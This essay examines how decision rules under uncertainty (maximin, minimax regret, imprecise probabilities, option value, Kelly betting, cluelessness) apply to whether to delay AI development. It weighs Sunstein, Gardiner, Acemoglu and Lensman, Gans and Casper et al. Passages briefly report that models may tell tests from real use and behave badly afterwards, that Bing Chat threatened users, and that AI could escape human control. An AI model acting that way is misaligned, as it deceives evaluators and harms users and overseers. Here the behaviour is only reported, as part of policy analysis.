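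Ord and colleagues argue that nobody can describe a plausible way for a falling pencil to end the world, so *not* dropping it seems just as likely to do so, and the two expected losses cancel. This is sensible, but it treats two unexplained possibilities as equally likely, which is a shaky principle in general. The levee formula gives a simpler reason to dismiss the worry. Even when harm is fairly likely, a precaution is worthwhile only if it prevents some of that harm, and someone who has no idea how a pencil could cause disaster has no reason to think that holding on to it would prevent one.

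This reply doesn't settle the case of AI, because people have described in some detail how AI could cause a catastrophe and what might reduce the danger. Their accounts may be wrong, but they favor precaution. Other accounts favor going ahead, such as Cowen's view that AI could protect humanity from other existential risks. Anyone considering a halt to AI development has to weigh both, but the case against research into controlling AI is much weaker.

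*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) defends the principle that the worse a possible disaster is, the less probable it needs to be to deserve serious attention. The paper compares warnings about AI with those of Roger Boisjoly and his fellow engineers before the *Challenger* space shuttle broke apart in 1986. It answers the worry about Pascal's mugging by pointing out that the probabilities people claim for AI disaster are "very far from tiny". That is a fair description, since the estimates are often 1 percent or higher, but it would not persuade a critic who thinks they are baseless, because a mugger can claim a high probability too. However, many of the people who build and study AI, including some who profit from it, share the concern, and this gives a listener a reason to believe the warnings that has no equivalent in the mugger's case.

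The possibility of model error need not leave people permanently alarmed, because further arguments and checks can reduce it. If two arguments for safety are independent and each is 99.9 percent likely to be sound, the chance that both fail is one in a million. If the risk of catastrophe is 1 percent when every argument fails, adding the second argument cuts the overall danger from unsound arguments from one in 100,000 to one in 100 million. Ord and colleagues recommend having one team try to assess the risk objectively while a second plays devil's advocate and tries to demonstrate a danger, with each repeatedly criticising the other's work. They also want scientists to test a model against smaller and more common accidents before trusting what it implies about rare ones. People can sometimes rely on extremely low probabilities, as they do with lotteries, where the mechanism is simple and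 anyone can check the odds against millions of tickets.

Their argument applies to their own paper, as they acknowledge. They consider a reader who is 90 percent sure that their paper is wrong and that a safety report's estimate of one in a billion should stand. The reader gives the remaining 10 percent credence to the paper's revised estimate of one in a million. The overall probability is then about one in ten million, still roughly a hundred times the report's figure.

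## How to choose when the probabilities cannot be trusted

Someone may accept that the chance of an AI catastrophe is more than negligible and still have no single probability to use in an expected value calculation. Decision theorists have devised rules that need only a range of probabilities, or none at all. Several favour precaution in simple cases, so people who fear AI sometimes appeal to them. A small example shows how the rules work and how easily their results reverse.

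### Four rules and one table

Suppose a government must either let companies proceed with advanced AI or make them delay it, and the AI will turn out to be either dangerous or benign. Delay gives researchers time to avert a catastrophe if the AI is dangerous, but sacrifices some of the benefits if it is benign. The figures are illustrative, and higher ones are better. Regret is how far a choice falls short of the best choice in the same circumstances.

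| | Proceed | Delay | Regret from proceeding | Regret from delaying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI is dangerous | −1,000 | 0 | 1,000 | 0 |
| AI is benign | +100 | +60 | 0 | 40 |

If p is the probability that AI is dangerous, the expected value of proceeding is 100 − 1,100p and that of delaying is 60 − 60p. Delay is better if p exceeds 40/1,040, or about 3.8 percent. Two officials who estimate p at 3 percent and 5 percent will therefore disagree about whether to delay, even though neither could defend such a precise figure.

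Maximin avoids that dispute because it does not use p. The worst result of proceeding is −1,000 and the worst result of delaying is 0, so the government should delay. Minimax regret gives the same answer, since proceeding could turn out 1,000 worse than delaying, while delaying could turn out only 40 worse than proceeding. Both rules favour delay whether the chance of danger is 50 percent or one in a billion.

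In 1989 the economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proposed a less extreme rule for imprecise probabilities, which are given as ranges instead of single numbers. The government works out each option's expected value at every probability in the range and picks the option whose lowest expected value is highest. If the danger lies between 1 and 20 percent, the lowest values are −120 for proceeding and 48 for delaying, so the rule favours delay. If the range is 0.1 to 2 percent, they are 78 and about 59, so the rule favours proceeding. In this table the rule amounts to treating the top of the range as the true probability, which is cautious, but new evidence that shifts the range can still change which option it favours.

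In *Deep uncertainty and incommensurability*, Stewart (2025) counts all three rules as forms of precaution. People can adopt them for different reasons. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* distinguishes pessimism about probabilities that nobody can determine precisely from a general policy of giving more weight to bad outcomes. Better evidence about AI would gradually remove the first reason for caution but not the second, because someone can give extra weight to a disaster even when they know its exact odds.

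### Adding a reckless rival

Many opponents of delay worry that a reckless rival will build advanced AI first if the government holds its own companies back. The table leaves this danger out. Suppose we add it as a third possibility, in which proceeding yields −100, because even winning such a race does harm, and delaying yields −1,200.

The worst result of delaying is now lower than the worst result of proceeding, so maximin favours proceeding. The greatest regret from delaying is 1,100, compared with 1,000 from proceeding, so minimax regret switches to proceeding as well.

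| Rule | Without the rival | With the rival |
|---|---|---|
| Expected value | Delay if the danger exceeds 3.8% | Delay if the danger exceeds 3.8% plus roughly the chance of the rival |
| Maximin | Delay | Proceed |
| Minimax regret | Delay | Proceed |
| Gilboa and Schmeidler, with the danger between 1% and 20% | Delay | Delay, unless the chance of the rival could be above about 16% |

The choice under maximin or minimax regret changes no matter how unlikely the rival is. Under expected value, a 5 percent chance of the rival raises the break-even point from 3.8 to about 8.9 percent, but a one in a billion chance makes no practical difference.

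A supporter of delay could respond by adding a fourth possibility, in which proceeding provokes a war. If the outcome in that case is worth −1,300 when the government proceeds and −50 when it delays, both rules switch back to delay. The recommendation therefore depends on which side thinks of the worst disaster, and neither side has to show that its disaster is likely.

Adding an option nobody would choose can also change which option minimax regret selects. Suppose the government could also launch a crash programme, worth 1,200 if AI is benign and −5,000 if it is dangerous. Minimax regret does not select the programme. But adding it to the original table, without the rival, raises the greatest regret from delaying to 1,140 and from proceeding to 1,100, so the rule now selects proceeding.

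People who use these rules must therefore first agree on which dangers and options to include. They can hardly do that without judging which ones are plausible, and judging plausibility is a rough way of judging probability.

### Sunstein on the risks of precaution

In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein made a similar objection, arguing that the strong version of the principle "leads in no direction at all". Every option, including doing nothing, creates some risk to health or the environment. A principle that forbids risky options until someone proves them safe therefore forbids regulation, inaction and everything in between.

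He thought the principle seems to give guidance only because people notice some risks and miss others. They mind a loss more than missing out on an equal gain. They tend to assume that nature is benign and that danger comes from human interference, and they worry most about hazards that come easily to mind. They also neglect probabilities and overlook a regulation's wider effects. With AI, for example, it is easier to picture a machine out of control than a patient who dies because delaying AI also delayed the discovery of a drug.

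Opposition to nuclear power is a standard example of a precaution that did harm. In *Kelly Bets On Civilization*, Scott Alexander quotes the computer scientist Scott Aaronson on the activists of the 1970s and 1980s who fought nuclear power for fear of meltdowns and radioactive waste. Aaronson says they drove up its cost and forced the world to rely more on fossil fuels, and so helped cause today's climate crisis. Alexander agrees about nuclear power. The activists had in effect considered the dangers of nuclear power but not the harm from the fossil fuels that would be used instead.

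Sunstein's objection is strongest against the Wingspread version of the principle and weaker against the Rio version, which covers only cost-effective measures. He accepted that a government can sensibly spend money to guard against a small chance of disaster, as governments do with terrorism.

Sunstein later defended a narrower principle. *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle* (2006) argues that it makes sense to take precautions against the worst case when an outcome could be catastrophic. His reasons were that people sometimes fail to appreciate the expected value of catastrophic losses, that politicians put off measures that cost money now and bring benefits much later, and that some dangers have no known probability. In a companion article, *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006), he treated irreversible harm separately and advised regulators to pay for the option of preventing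 it later.

The narrower principle avoids much of the paralysis because most precautions do not have catastrophic side effects. But it does not settle the case of the reckless rival, where both proceeding and delaying could end in catastrophe.

### Gardiner's conditions

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner tried to specify when maximin is reasonable. Gardiner (2004), in *Ethics and Global Climate Change*, would restrict the core use of the precautionary principle to situations that meet three conditions, which he took from John Rawls's theory of justice:

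- the people choosing do not know the relevant probabilities, or have good reason to doubt them
- they care little for what they might gain by taking the risk
- they face outcomes that they could not accept

Gardiner later illustrated the conditions with a choice between two options. The first brings either $100 or a bullet, and the second either $50 or a slap on the wrist. Someone who knows nothing about the odds is wise to take the second, because an extra $50 is not worth the possibility of being shot. If they knew the chance of being shot was one in ten million, they might reasonably take the first.

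He also required that a threat be credible. Hopster, who defends a version of the principle for climate policy, says that scholars of the subject all seem to agree on this, despite their other disagreements. The requirement keeps far-fetched disasters out of the table, but someone still has to decide which ones are far-fetched.

Gardiner thought climate change meets the conditions. Its effects might be catastrophic, nobody knows the probability of an abrupt change, and economists had estimated that stabilising emissions would cost about 2 percent of world production. He quoted the economist Thomas Schelling's calculation that a loss of that size would delay the doubling of Americans' income from 2060 to 2062.

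Other philosophers have objected to this use of Rawls. *There is no core to precaution* (2009) denies that Gardiner's conditions capture people's intuitions about precaution and proposes a few practices from navigation instead. Steigleder, Graf Keyserlingk and Richter (2024), in *The Argument from Catastrophe in Climate Change*, point out that the people in Rawls's thought experiment choose between two clearly defined options, one of which is tolerable even at its worst. Governments are not guaranteed a tolerable option, because measures against climate change may carry catastrophic risks themselves, and a government that adopts an ambitious policy may lose power to one that abandons it or see polluting industries move abroad.

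### Does AI meet the conditions?

Lawfare, an American website on law and national security, has published an argument that AI is a prime example of a technology that calls for maximin. On this view, adopting a regulation that reduces a meaningful risk of catastrophe is better than waiting until somebody can measure its costs and benefits. The case for maximin is more mixed under Gardiner's conditions.

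The condition about probabilities is the easiest to meet. Narayanan and Kapoor attacked extinction estimates to oppose restrictions, but their argument also supports the view that this condition is met. In *We simply do not know*, Sunstein asks whether the chance of horrific harm from AI within 50 years is 10, 20, 40 or 60 percent, and on what basis anyone could decide. But he thinks complete ignorance is rare, and that regulators can usually settle on a range, such as between 1 and 5 percent. People who can agree on a range no longer need maximin, because they can use Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule.

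The condition about gains is harder to meet for AI. Sunstein thinks that eliminating the worst cases would also mean losing "extraordinary gains" in money, health and safety. He also suspects that the condition makes the argument trivial, since people should obviously remove a danger of catastrophe if they give up almost nothing by doing so. A permanent halt to AI clearly fails the condition. A two-year delay comes closer to meeting it because most of the benefits would still arrive, only two years late, as in Schelling's calculation, though patients who die during the delay would miss them altogether.

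Gardiner partly anticipates this problem by saying that people care little about the gains "at least relative to the possibly catastrophic costs". In the table, a loss of 40 is small compared with a loss of 1,000. But people who compare losses this way can justify almost any sacrifice by describing a bad enough catastrophe, unless they also ask how likely it is.

Proceeding with AI could lead to outcomes that nobody could accept, but maximin favours caution only if the cautious option avoids outcomes that are just as bad. Whether it does depends on other countries and companies, because a government can halt its own developers but cannot control whether a reckless rival exists. A slowdown that all the leading developers joined would therefore fit the conditions for using maximin much better than a halt by one country. Measures such as research on AI control fit them best, because they give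 up very little and do not hand the lead to a rival.

Sunstein proposes that regulators ask two questions: how much worse is the worst case than the other bad outcomes, and what would they give up by following maximin? They can often answer both without knowing any probabilities. Suppose that a new technology could either bring $2 billion a year in net benefits or cause a $10 million loss. Regulators following maximin would ban it, which would be foolish if the country could easily bear the loss. Sunstein also imagines a society that faces many possible catastrophes, along with other very harmful hazards that are up to 90 percent likely. If it followed maximin, it might spend everything on the possible catastrophes and have nothing left for the likely harms.

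Despite these reservations, Sunstein concludes that strong protective measures are reasonable when catastrophe is possible, its probability is unknown, and waiting to learn more would be imprudent. He includes AI among his examples, and adds that "if we end up taking too many precautions, well, so be it". That remark is hard to reconcile with his earlier writing, where he insisted that excessive precautions can kill people too. It is easier to accept for measures that a government can later undo.

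### One system or all of them

Anyone who applies a precautionary rule to AI must decide whether to judge each new system separately or all of them together. The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh raised this problem in a reply to a paper by Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne on how humanity might survive extremely powerful AI. Cappelen and colleagues describe four "survival stories". Scientific obstacles might stop anyone from building such systems, or humanity might ban them. If people do build them, the systems might have goals that leave humanity alone, or people might reliably detect and disable the dangerous ones. Humanity is destroyed only if all four stories fail. They argue that ruling out a significant risk would take unreasonable confidence in these stories. For example, someone who gives each story a 60 percent chance of coming true if the earlier ones fail should put the risk at about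 2.6 percent.

Vredenburgh doubts that the precautionary principle would lead politicians to a ban. In her rough version, decision-makers should not choose a policy that has a suitable likelihood of very serious harm. Suppose a government sets the limit at 1 percent, and developers plan a hundred releases, each of which adds a 0.1 percent chance of catastrophe. Every release passes if the government judges it separately, but together they carry a risk of about 9.5 percent. The principle does not specify whether to judge the releases separately or together. Vredenburgh adds that it might even require going ahead with a single release, because the added risk is so small and the benefits are significant. It is also hard to object to the release that crosses the limit, because a realistic limit is vague.

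Expected value does better here, at least if someone can say how much risk each release adds. Suppose a catastrophe would cause a loss of 1,000, and each release brings a benefit of 0.5 and a 0.1 percent chance of catastrophe. The expected loss from each release is 1, which is more than the benefit, so the government should refuse it. It should also refuse the hundred together, because their benefits would total at most 50 and their expected loss would be about 95.

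But Vredenburgh thinks some of the danger may build up in ways that nobody could trace to particular releases. She draws on the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh's distinction between decisive risks, such as a deliberate nuclear attack, and risks that accumulate as AI weakens many connected institutions. Her example of the second kind is a financial crisis. Over decades, banks held less and less cash in reserve, and a bank that ran short could borrow from another, so no failure was serious enough to prompt stricter rules. Eventually the system was so fragile that a single shock could bring it down. A regulator who checked AI systems one at a time could miss a similar decline. Vredenburgh therefore wants people to develop tests of how vulnerable whole social systems are to AI, like the stress tests that central banks now run. Given how slowly politicians have responded to climate change, she doubts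 that they will consider decisions about AI together.

### Pascal's wager and tiny probabilities

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor compare some arguments for caution to Pascal's wager. Blaise Pascal argued that it is rational to believe in God however small the chance that God exists, because an unbeliever risks an infinite loss. Similarly, someone who counts every person who might ever live can treat extinction as so great a loss that preventing it always comes first. Narayanan and Kapoor add that even if only people alive today count, a 1 percent risk of billions of deaths would seem to justify drastic measures, such as stopping AI development. But they think it would be very unwise to act on a number with so little basis.

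The first complaint is about a real problem with expected value. Suppose extinction would prevent a hundred trillion future lives, and some project would reduce the probability of extinction by one in a billion. The project would save 100,000 lives in expectation, so maximizing expected value would mean going ahead even if the project were certain to kill 50,000 people. Most people would reject a method that gives this result.

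Some thinkers have proposed ignoring probabilities below some threshold. The eighteenth-century naturalist Buffon suggested one in 10,000, which was about the chance that a healthy man of 56 would die in the next 24 hours, a danger such a man does not worry about. The philosopher Bradley Monton has suggested a far lower limit, about one in two quadrillion. Any such limit is somewhat arbitrary and has the same problem as Vredenburgh's. A danger with a probability of one in 2,000 is above Buffon's limit, but someone could divide it into ten scenarios of one in 20,000 and ignore them all. An alternative is to cap how bad any outcome can be, so that adding more future people eventually makes no difference.

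The usual reply is that the probabilities claimed for AI are far from tiny, and this holds even for fairly sceptical estimates. In the forecasting tournament that Narayanan and Kapoor discuss, the median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3 percent, and the median experienced forecaster put it at 0.38 percent. Even the lower figure is 38 times Buffon's limit. With eight billion people alive, it amounts to about 30 million expected deaths, not counting future generations.

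This reply answers the comparison with Pascal, but it does not show that governments should delay AI. Both medians are below the 3.8 percent at which delay becomes the better choice in the first table. If the catastrophe were ten times as bad, at −10,000, that threshold would fall to about 0.4 percent. The median expert's estimate would then favour delay, but the median forecaster's would still be slightly too low.

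Tiny probabilities do matter to an individual's decision. One researcher or donor might reduce the risk by only one in a billion, which would save about eight lives in expectation if the catastrophe would kill everyone alive. A person can reasonably hesitate to give up a career for such a small chance of making a difference. This objection is much weaker for a government, whose policies could change the risk by whole percentage points.

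### Betting everything

Maximising expected value can also mean taking too much risk. In *Kelly Bets On Civilization*, Alexander imagines a gambler who starts with $1,000 and can bet any amount once a day, at double or nothing, on a coin flip that he guesses correctly 75 percent of the time. Each dollar he bets becomes $1.50 on average, so he would maximise his expected winnings by betting everything every time. After five flips he would have about $7,600 on average, but a 76 percent chance of having nothing. After 50 flips he would almost certainly be ruined, though the average would still be enormous because of the tiny chance that he won every flip.

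The Kelly criterion gives the share of his money a gambler should bet to make it grow as fast as possible in the long run. For a double-or-nothing bet the share is 2p − 1, where p is the chance of winning, so a gambler with a 75% chance should bet half. If he starts with $1,000, then wins three flips and loses one, in any order, he finishes with about $1,690, whereas betting everything on each flip would leave him with nothing.

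Alexander regards science and technology as excellent bets. Leaded gasoline and thalidomide did great harm, but society mostly recovered and could go on inventing. He objects to developing a technology that could destroy the world, because that means betting everything. If people tried ten technologies like nuclear power, each with an even chance of going well, he expects that a few people would die in accidents and everyone else would prosper. If they tried ten like AI at the same odds, humanity would have only a 1 in 1,024 chance of surviving them all.

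That result depends heavily on the even odds. If each technology had a 1 percent chance of destroying the world, humanity would have a 90 percent chance of surviving all ten. At 10 percent each, the chance would be 35 percent. The Kelly criterion would never allow a bet of everything unless winning was certain, so it would rule out any activity with the slightest chance of ending the world. Alexander does not go that far. He says the first vaccination had a minute chance of killing everyone, but accepts that people were right to try it. To distinguish vaccination from AI, he needs at least a rough probability.

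A society that never builds AI is also at risk. If other dangers had a 0.2 percent chance of destroying civilisation each year, the risk over a century would be about 18 percent. Building an AI that ended those dangers would be safer than abstaining, even if it carried a one-time 5 percent risk of destroying civilisation. This illustrates Cowen's point that no safe status quo exists. Alexander himself finds it "pretty depressing" to imagine a world where nobody ever tries to build AI.

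His argument supports making the bet smaller or improving the odds more than it supports never betting. Developers might say that they already proceed in small steps, testing each model before building the next. That would be like the gambler's half bets if people could recover from every possible failure, but it would not help if one failed step could end human control.

### When doubt favours neither side

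All these arguments assume that people can at least tell which outcomes count for and against a choice. In *Cluelessness* (2016), the philosopher Hilary Greaves examines a deeper doubt about that assumption, beginning with someone who stops to help an old woman across the road. Both then walk home slightly later than they would have, and delay other people by a few seconds. Some of those people will conceive a child that day, and even a small delay is very likely to change which child they conceive. That child's life will affect many others, and their descendants after them. These effects do not fade over time, so nearly all the consequences of the good deed are unforeseeable.

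Greaves argues that the good and bad effects are unlikely to cancel out, because the sum of many random gains and losses tends to move away from zero. If an act had 10,000 later effects, each equally likely to add or subtract one unit of value, the total would typically be about 100 units above or below zero. That could easily outweigh the benefit to the old woman, so nobody can be confident that helping her will make the world better in the end.

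Greaves does not think this should trouble anyone who has to decide. Helping the old woman might lead to the birth of a tyrant, but so might walking past her. The helper has no more reason to expect one than the other, so she can treat them as equally likely, and they cancel out in her calculation of expected value. This argument uses the principle of indifference, which gave inconsistent answers about the future of AI because that future can be divided into possibilities in many ways. Greaves thinks the principle is much safer in cases like this, where each possible outcome of one choice has an exact counterpart under the other.

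Greaves is mainly concerned with what she calls complex cluelessness, where people have specific reasons to expect particular long-run effects, but the reasons differ in kind and support different conclusions. A pause in AI development is an example. It might give safety researchers time to catch up, or it might let a less careful country take the lead. Developers might accumulate computing power during the pause and then advance suddenly. A government strong enough to enforce the pause might misuse its power. None of these effects has a matching opposite, so we cannot assume that they cancel out.

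The philosopher Andreas Mogensen's *Maximal cluelessness* (2019) considers the maximality rule, which applies when someone holds a set of probabilities rather than a single one. Under this rule, one option is better than another only if it has the higher expected value at every probability in the set. If neither is better, the person may choose either. In the original table, if the chance of danger lies between 1 and 20 percent, delay is worse at the bottom of that range and better at the top, so the rule permits both delaying and proceeding. Mogensen concludes that no compelling theory of choice takes the long-term future into account, reflects how uncertain people are about it, and still supports the usual priorities of effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to decide how to do the most good.

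Later writers have applied the same reasoning to AI. Anthony DiGiovanni, in *Should you go with your best guess?*, argues that the evidence may give no reason to weigh conflicting considerations in one particular way. He thinks people should then suspend judgement, which is different from adjusting an estimate because the model behind it might be wrong. *A note against the maximality rule*, a critical response to DiGiovanni's work, gives the example of someone who puts the chance that a pause would reduce existential risk between 45 and 65 percent.

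Suppose a pause would lower the risk by one percentage point if it worked and raise it by one point if it backfired. With a 65 percent chance of working, it would lower the risk by 0.3 points on average, but with a 45 percent chance it would raise the risk by 0.1 points. The maximality rule therefore permits both pausing and carrying on. Someone who settled on the middle of the range, 55 percent, would expect a reduction of 0.1 points and favour the pause. If the risk without a pause is fixed, Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule, though designed for caution, rejects the pause because it might make things slightly worse.

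Complex cluelessness is a problem for both sides of the AI debate. Those who argue for a pause by appealing to the vast number of future lives at stake also have to consider how a pause might endanger those lives. Those who want to proceed face the same difficulty when they say that AI will protect humanity from other dangers for centuries. The problem is less damaging to arguments about the next few decades, because people have better evidence about how a policy would affect those now alive. It can still apply to near-term measures that look harmless, however. Research on controlling AI might prevent a catastrophe, but it also makes AI systems more useful, which may encourage companies to deploy them sooner.

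## Whether waiting will bring the missing knowledge in time

People who cannot tell whether a pause in AI development would do good or harm may want to learn more before they choose, but there are two ways to wait. One is to delay the technology until researchers know whether it is safe, which requires restricting developers first. The other is to delay regulation until researchers know whether the technology is dangerous, which lets development continue in the meantime. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the AI Futures Project proposes delaying superintelligence to 2040 so that the world is ready when it comes. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, made the opposite choice in 2024 when he vetoed an AI safety bill, writing that the state's approach must rest on "empirical evidence and science" (quoted in Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, 2025).

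### The value of keeping a choice open

In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, showed that a decision people cannot undo should meet a stricter standard than one they can. Arrow and Fisher's example was natural land that a developer might build on. If people expect to learn more later, leaving the land alone has an extra benefit, which economists call option value, because they can still build next year but cannot restore a wilderness once they have built on it.

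A company that publishes an AI model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, cannot get them back, because anyone can copy them. Suppose there is an 80 percent chance that a model is harmless, in which case publishing it brings benefits of 10 this year and 90 in later years. Suppose there is also a 20 percent chance that criminals will learn to do great damage with it, in which case publishing it still brings benefits of 10 this year but causes a loss of 300 in later years.

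If the company publishes now, the expected value is 10 + 0.8 × 90 − 0.2 × 300, or 22. That is better than never publishing, which is worth 0, or publishing a year late without having learned anything, which is worth 12. But if a year of testing would show whether the model is dangerous, the company could wait and publish only if the model proved harmless, which is worth 0.8 × 90, or 72. Waiting gives up this year's 10 but avoids an expected loss of 60.

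This result requires that the company cannot undo its choice and that it learns something from the tests, but it does not depend on maximin or any special dislike of risk. If the company could withdraw the model after a bad test result, publishing at once would be worth 82 and waiting would be a mistake. If it cannot, and the tests would catch only some dangerous models, waiting is worth 12 plus 60 times the share they catch, so it beats publishing now only if they catch more than one in six.

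### When expecting to learn justifies caution

Often the question is how much of something to use, not whether to use it. In *Scientific Progress and Irreversibility* (2000), the economists Christian Gollier, Bruno Jullien and Nicolas Treich considered a product whose use today may cause damage later, as emissions of a gas might. They asked whether people should use less of it now because they expect scientists to eventually find out how harmful it is.

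Expecting to learn more about a product's risks affects its users in two ways. They will be able to cut back if the news is bad, which makes using the product today less dangerous. But they will also take bigger risks if the news is good, which makes their future more variable, and prudent people keep more in reserve when their future is more variable. Gollier and his colleagues found that, for a standard family of preferences, the second effect is stronger only if prudence is more than twice risk aversion.

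If u is the satisfaction a person gets from income c, risk aversion is −u″/u′ and prudence is −u‴/u″, where each prime stands for one differentiation with respect to c. Economists often assume preferences for which risk aversion is γ/c and prudence is (γ + 1)/c. The condition that prudence exceed twice risk aversion then becomes γ + 1 > 2γ, so γ must be less than 1.

A person with a γ of 1 would be indifferent to a coin flip that either doubled or halved their income. The condition therefore holds only for people who would accept even odds of doubling their income or losing somewhat more than half of it. Most people are probably more cautious than that, so the prospect of better knowledge gives them a reason to use *more* of the product today, because they can cut back later.

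They might still use very little of it, since the result concerns only the effect of expecting to learn, not the effect of the danger itself. The result matters most when people can adjust as they go. If they cannot reverse what they have done, option value gives them a separate reason for caution. Still, "we will know more later" is not a complete argument for precaution on its own.

### Two economic models of AI

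Economists who have applied these ideas to AI disagree about whether society should slow down. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, model an economy in which each industry can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology might turn out to have disastrous uses, and an industry that has adopted it by then may be unable to switch back. Each year without a disaster makes people more confident that none will come.

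They find that industries should adopt the technology gradually, starting with those where a disaster would do the least damage. In their main example, there is a 20 percent chance that a disaster will ever happen, and if it does, the expected wait is about 20 years. Half the industries using the technology when disaster strikes cannot give it up, and the damage ranges from one to five times an industry's output. Full adoption should take about 40 years if the new technology improves 0.6 percentage points a year faster than the old one, and almost 60 years if it improves 1.8 points faster.

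Acemoglu and Lensman argue that a technology that improves faster should be adopted more slowly. They assume that damage grows with the technology's power, so faster improvement makes a disaster worse. Faster improvement also makes the loss from a short delay smaller relative to the gains still to come. They add that, without regulation, companies will adopt the technology too quickly if other people bear part of the damage. Governments could tax its use, or keep it out of the most dangerous industries until the risk has fallen far enough.

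The 40- and 60-year figures depend heavily on the example's assumption that the new technology starts out no better than the old one. Under that assumption, the model's formula implies that even the safest industry should wait about 18 years in the slower-growth case. If the new technology were 50 percent more productive from the start, the safest industries should adopt it at once and the last after about 29 years. The example is therefore better evidence for adopting AI in stages than for any particular timetable.

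In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, people learn as time passes, whether or not anyone uses the technology. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, calls this "lab learning" and instead assumes that harm can show up only where people use AI, so wider use makes them more likely to notice it. In his model, if AI is harmful and 40 percent of the economy uses it, there is a 40 percent chance of finding out before the next period.

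A two-period example shows how much this matters. Suppose that in each period full use of AI brings a benefit of 1 and, if AI is harmful, also does damage of 3. An optimist puts the chance of harm at 25 percent and a pessimist at 35 percent. If neither could learn more, the optimist would use AI everywhere and the pessimist nowhere, because using AI breaks even when the chance of harm is one in three. The table gives the share of the economy in which each should use AI in the first period, assuming that lab tests, where available, would show by the second period whether AI is harmful.

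| How people learn about harm | Optimist | Pessimist |
|---|---|---|
| They learn nothing | 100% | 0% |
| From lab tests, and they can stop using AI | 100% | 0% |
| From lab tests, and they cannot stop | 0% | 0% |
| From use, and they can stop | 100% | 100% |
| From use, and they cannot stop | 75% | 46% |

If people can stop using AI, even the pessimist should use it everywhere, because the expected loss in the first period is only 0.05 and there is a 65 percent chance of finding that AI is harmless and gaining 1 in the second. If they cannot stop, the optimist should hold back a little and the pessimist should try AI on a limited scale. *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, a summary from Economic Policy, the journal that published the paper, describes the precautionary argument as "turned on its head". This is true when people can stop, but not for the optimist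 who cannot.

The two models give different results mainly because learning comes from a different source in each. When people cannot stop using AI, replacing lab tests with learning from use raises the optimist's best level of use from 0 to 75 percent and the pessimist's from 0 to 46 percent. Acemoglu and Lensman acknowledge that early use might help people learn, and suggest that this could justify experiments in a few industries.

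### Which kind of learning suits AI

Gans writes about misinformation, lost jobs and disruption in schools. These harms depend on how people respond to AI, so laboratory tests may not reveal them. For example, tests might show that students learn less when a chatbot can write their essays, but not that schools would later find better ways to teach with it. His assumption is more realistic for harms like these, which appear gradually and leave people time to react.

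Loss of control is different because, as Häggström warned, there might be nobody left to learn from the failure. In Gans's model, a pessimist benefits from trying AI because they can stop in a second period. Without that period, the experiment has no value, so the model doesn't support running a system that could overpower people in order to find out whether it will.

Years without a disaster are not very reassuring if nobody has yet built a system capable of causing one, so time helps only if researchers use it to discover something. This is a weakness in Acemoglu and Lensman's assumption. In their example, the estimated chance of disaster falls from 20 percent to about 8 percent after 20 quiet years.

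Prediction can sometimes replace experience. The refrigerant Freon belongs to a group of chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Scientists predicted this damage before anyone detected it, and the prediction led people to look for it, according to the historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway, whom Casper and colleagues quote. The scientists had a theory of how the chemicals behaved in the atmosphere, but Narayanan and Kapoor say nobody has such a theory for advanced AI.

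Both models are about how widely people use a technology, not how powerful developers make it. A society could use today's AI in every industry, learning from it as Gans recommends, while holding back the training of more powerful systems. Gans also wants governments to fund AI designs that the market neglects, so that people can switch if the leading design proves harmful. His example is nuclear power, where early choices made for military reasons shaped the reactors that civilian industry later used.

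### Whether rules should wait for evidence

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls this problem the "evidence dilemma". Option value helps explain why governments find it hard to choose between acting early and waiting for proof, because a mistake either way could be difficult to reverse. Bengio and colleagues warn that models have become better at distinguishing tests from real use, so a model may behave well in a test and badly afterwards. This makes evidence from lab tests less reliable just as governments need it. In *Expert Comment*, written for the University of Oxford, Osborne and Barez (2026) see an urgent need for better tools to measure the safety of advanced AI.

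People may take a long time to agree even when the evidence is good. Cotra (2026), in *Science and speculation*, compares science to a court, which excludes rumours even when they are informative. Strict standards give people with different starting beliefs something they can all accept, and Cotra is more sympathetic than most people worried about AI to Narayanan and Kapoor's demand for solid evidence, though she disagrees with them about the danger. But strict standards also make science slower than its most far-sighted members. Svante Arrhenius first estimated how much carbon dioxide emissions would warm the planet in 1896, 94 years before the first report of the UN's climate panel. A government that waits for consensus may therefore wait many years after someone has found the right answer.

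Casper and colleagues object that the evidence governments are waiting for is biased as well as slow. Companies disclose what suits them. After Bing Chat threatened some users in February 2023, Microsoft fixed the problem without publishing a report on its cause. Some harms are also much easier to measure than others. Researchers can readily train a model not to insult an ethnic group, for instance, but subtler prejudices remain in the words it associates with that group.

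Past success can mislead people about failures that have not happened yet. The space shuttle *Challenger* flew successfully nine times before it broke apart, and Casper and colleagues say this record led engineers to neglect warnings. Nine successes were not strong evidence of safety, since Laplace's rule would still have put the chance of failure on the tenth flight at one in 11.

Casper and colleagues also compare calls for more evidence on AI with the tobacco industry's efforts to delay regulation in the 1960s. The comparison is a good reason to check who is asking for proof and what they stand to gain, but it does not show that the request is wrong. By 1965 researchers had large studies linking smoking to deaths, but nobody has comparable evidence that AI will escape human control.

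Casper and colleagues base their best argument on a distinction between substantive rules and process rules. Substantive rules limit what developers may do with AI, as a ban on an ingredient limits what a food company may sell. Process rules govern how developers go about their work, as a law on nutrition labels does for food companies. Casper and colleagues accept that weak evidence can be a reason to postpone a substantive rule, but they think it is a reason to adopt process rules sooner, because these rules produce the missing evidence. They list 15 goals for process rules, including registration of the most advanced models, independent risk assessments, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. By their count in February 2025, the European Union had fully enacted nine, while Britain and the United States had each enacted one, the creation of a government institute to study AI.

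Without a duty to record dangers, companies have a reason not to look for them. The paper quotes legal advice warning businesses that an engineer's email about a design flaw could later help someone sue them. Such a duty would remove the advantage of staying silent. A government that waits for evidence before making any rules may therefore prevent some of that evidence from being produced.

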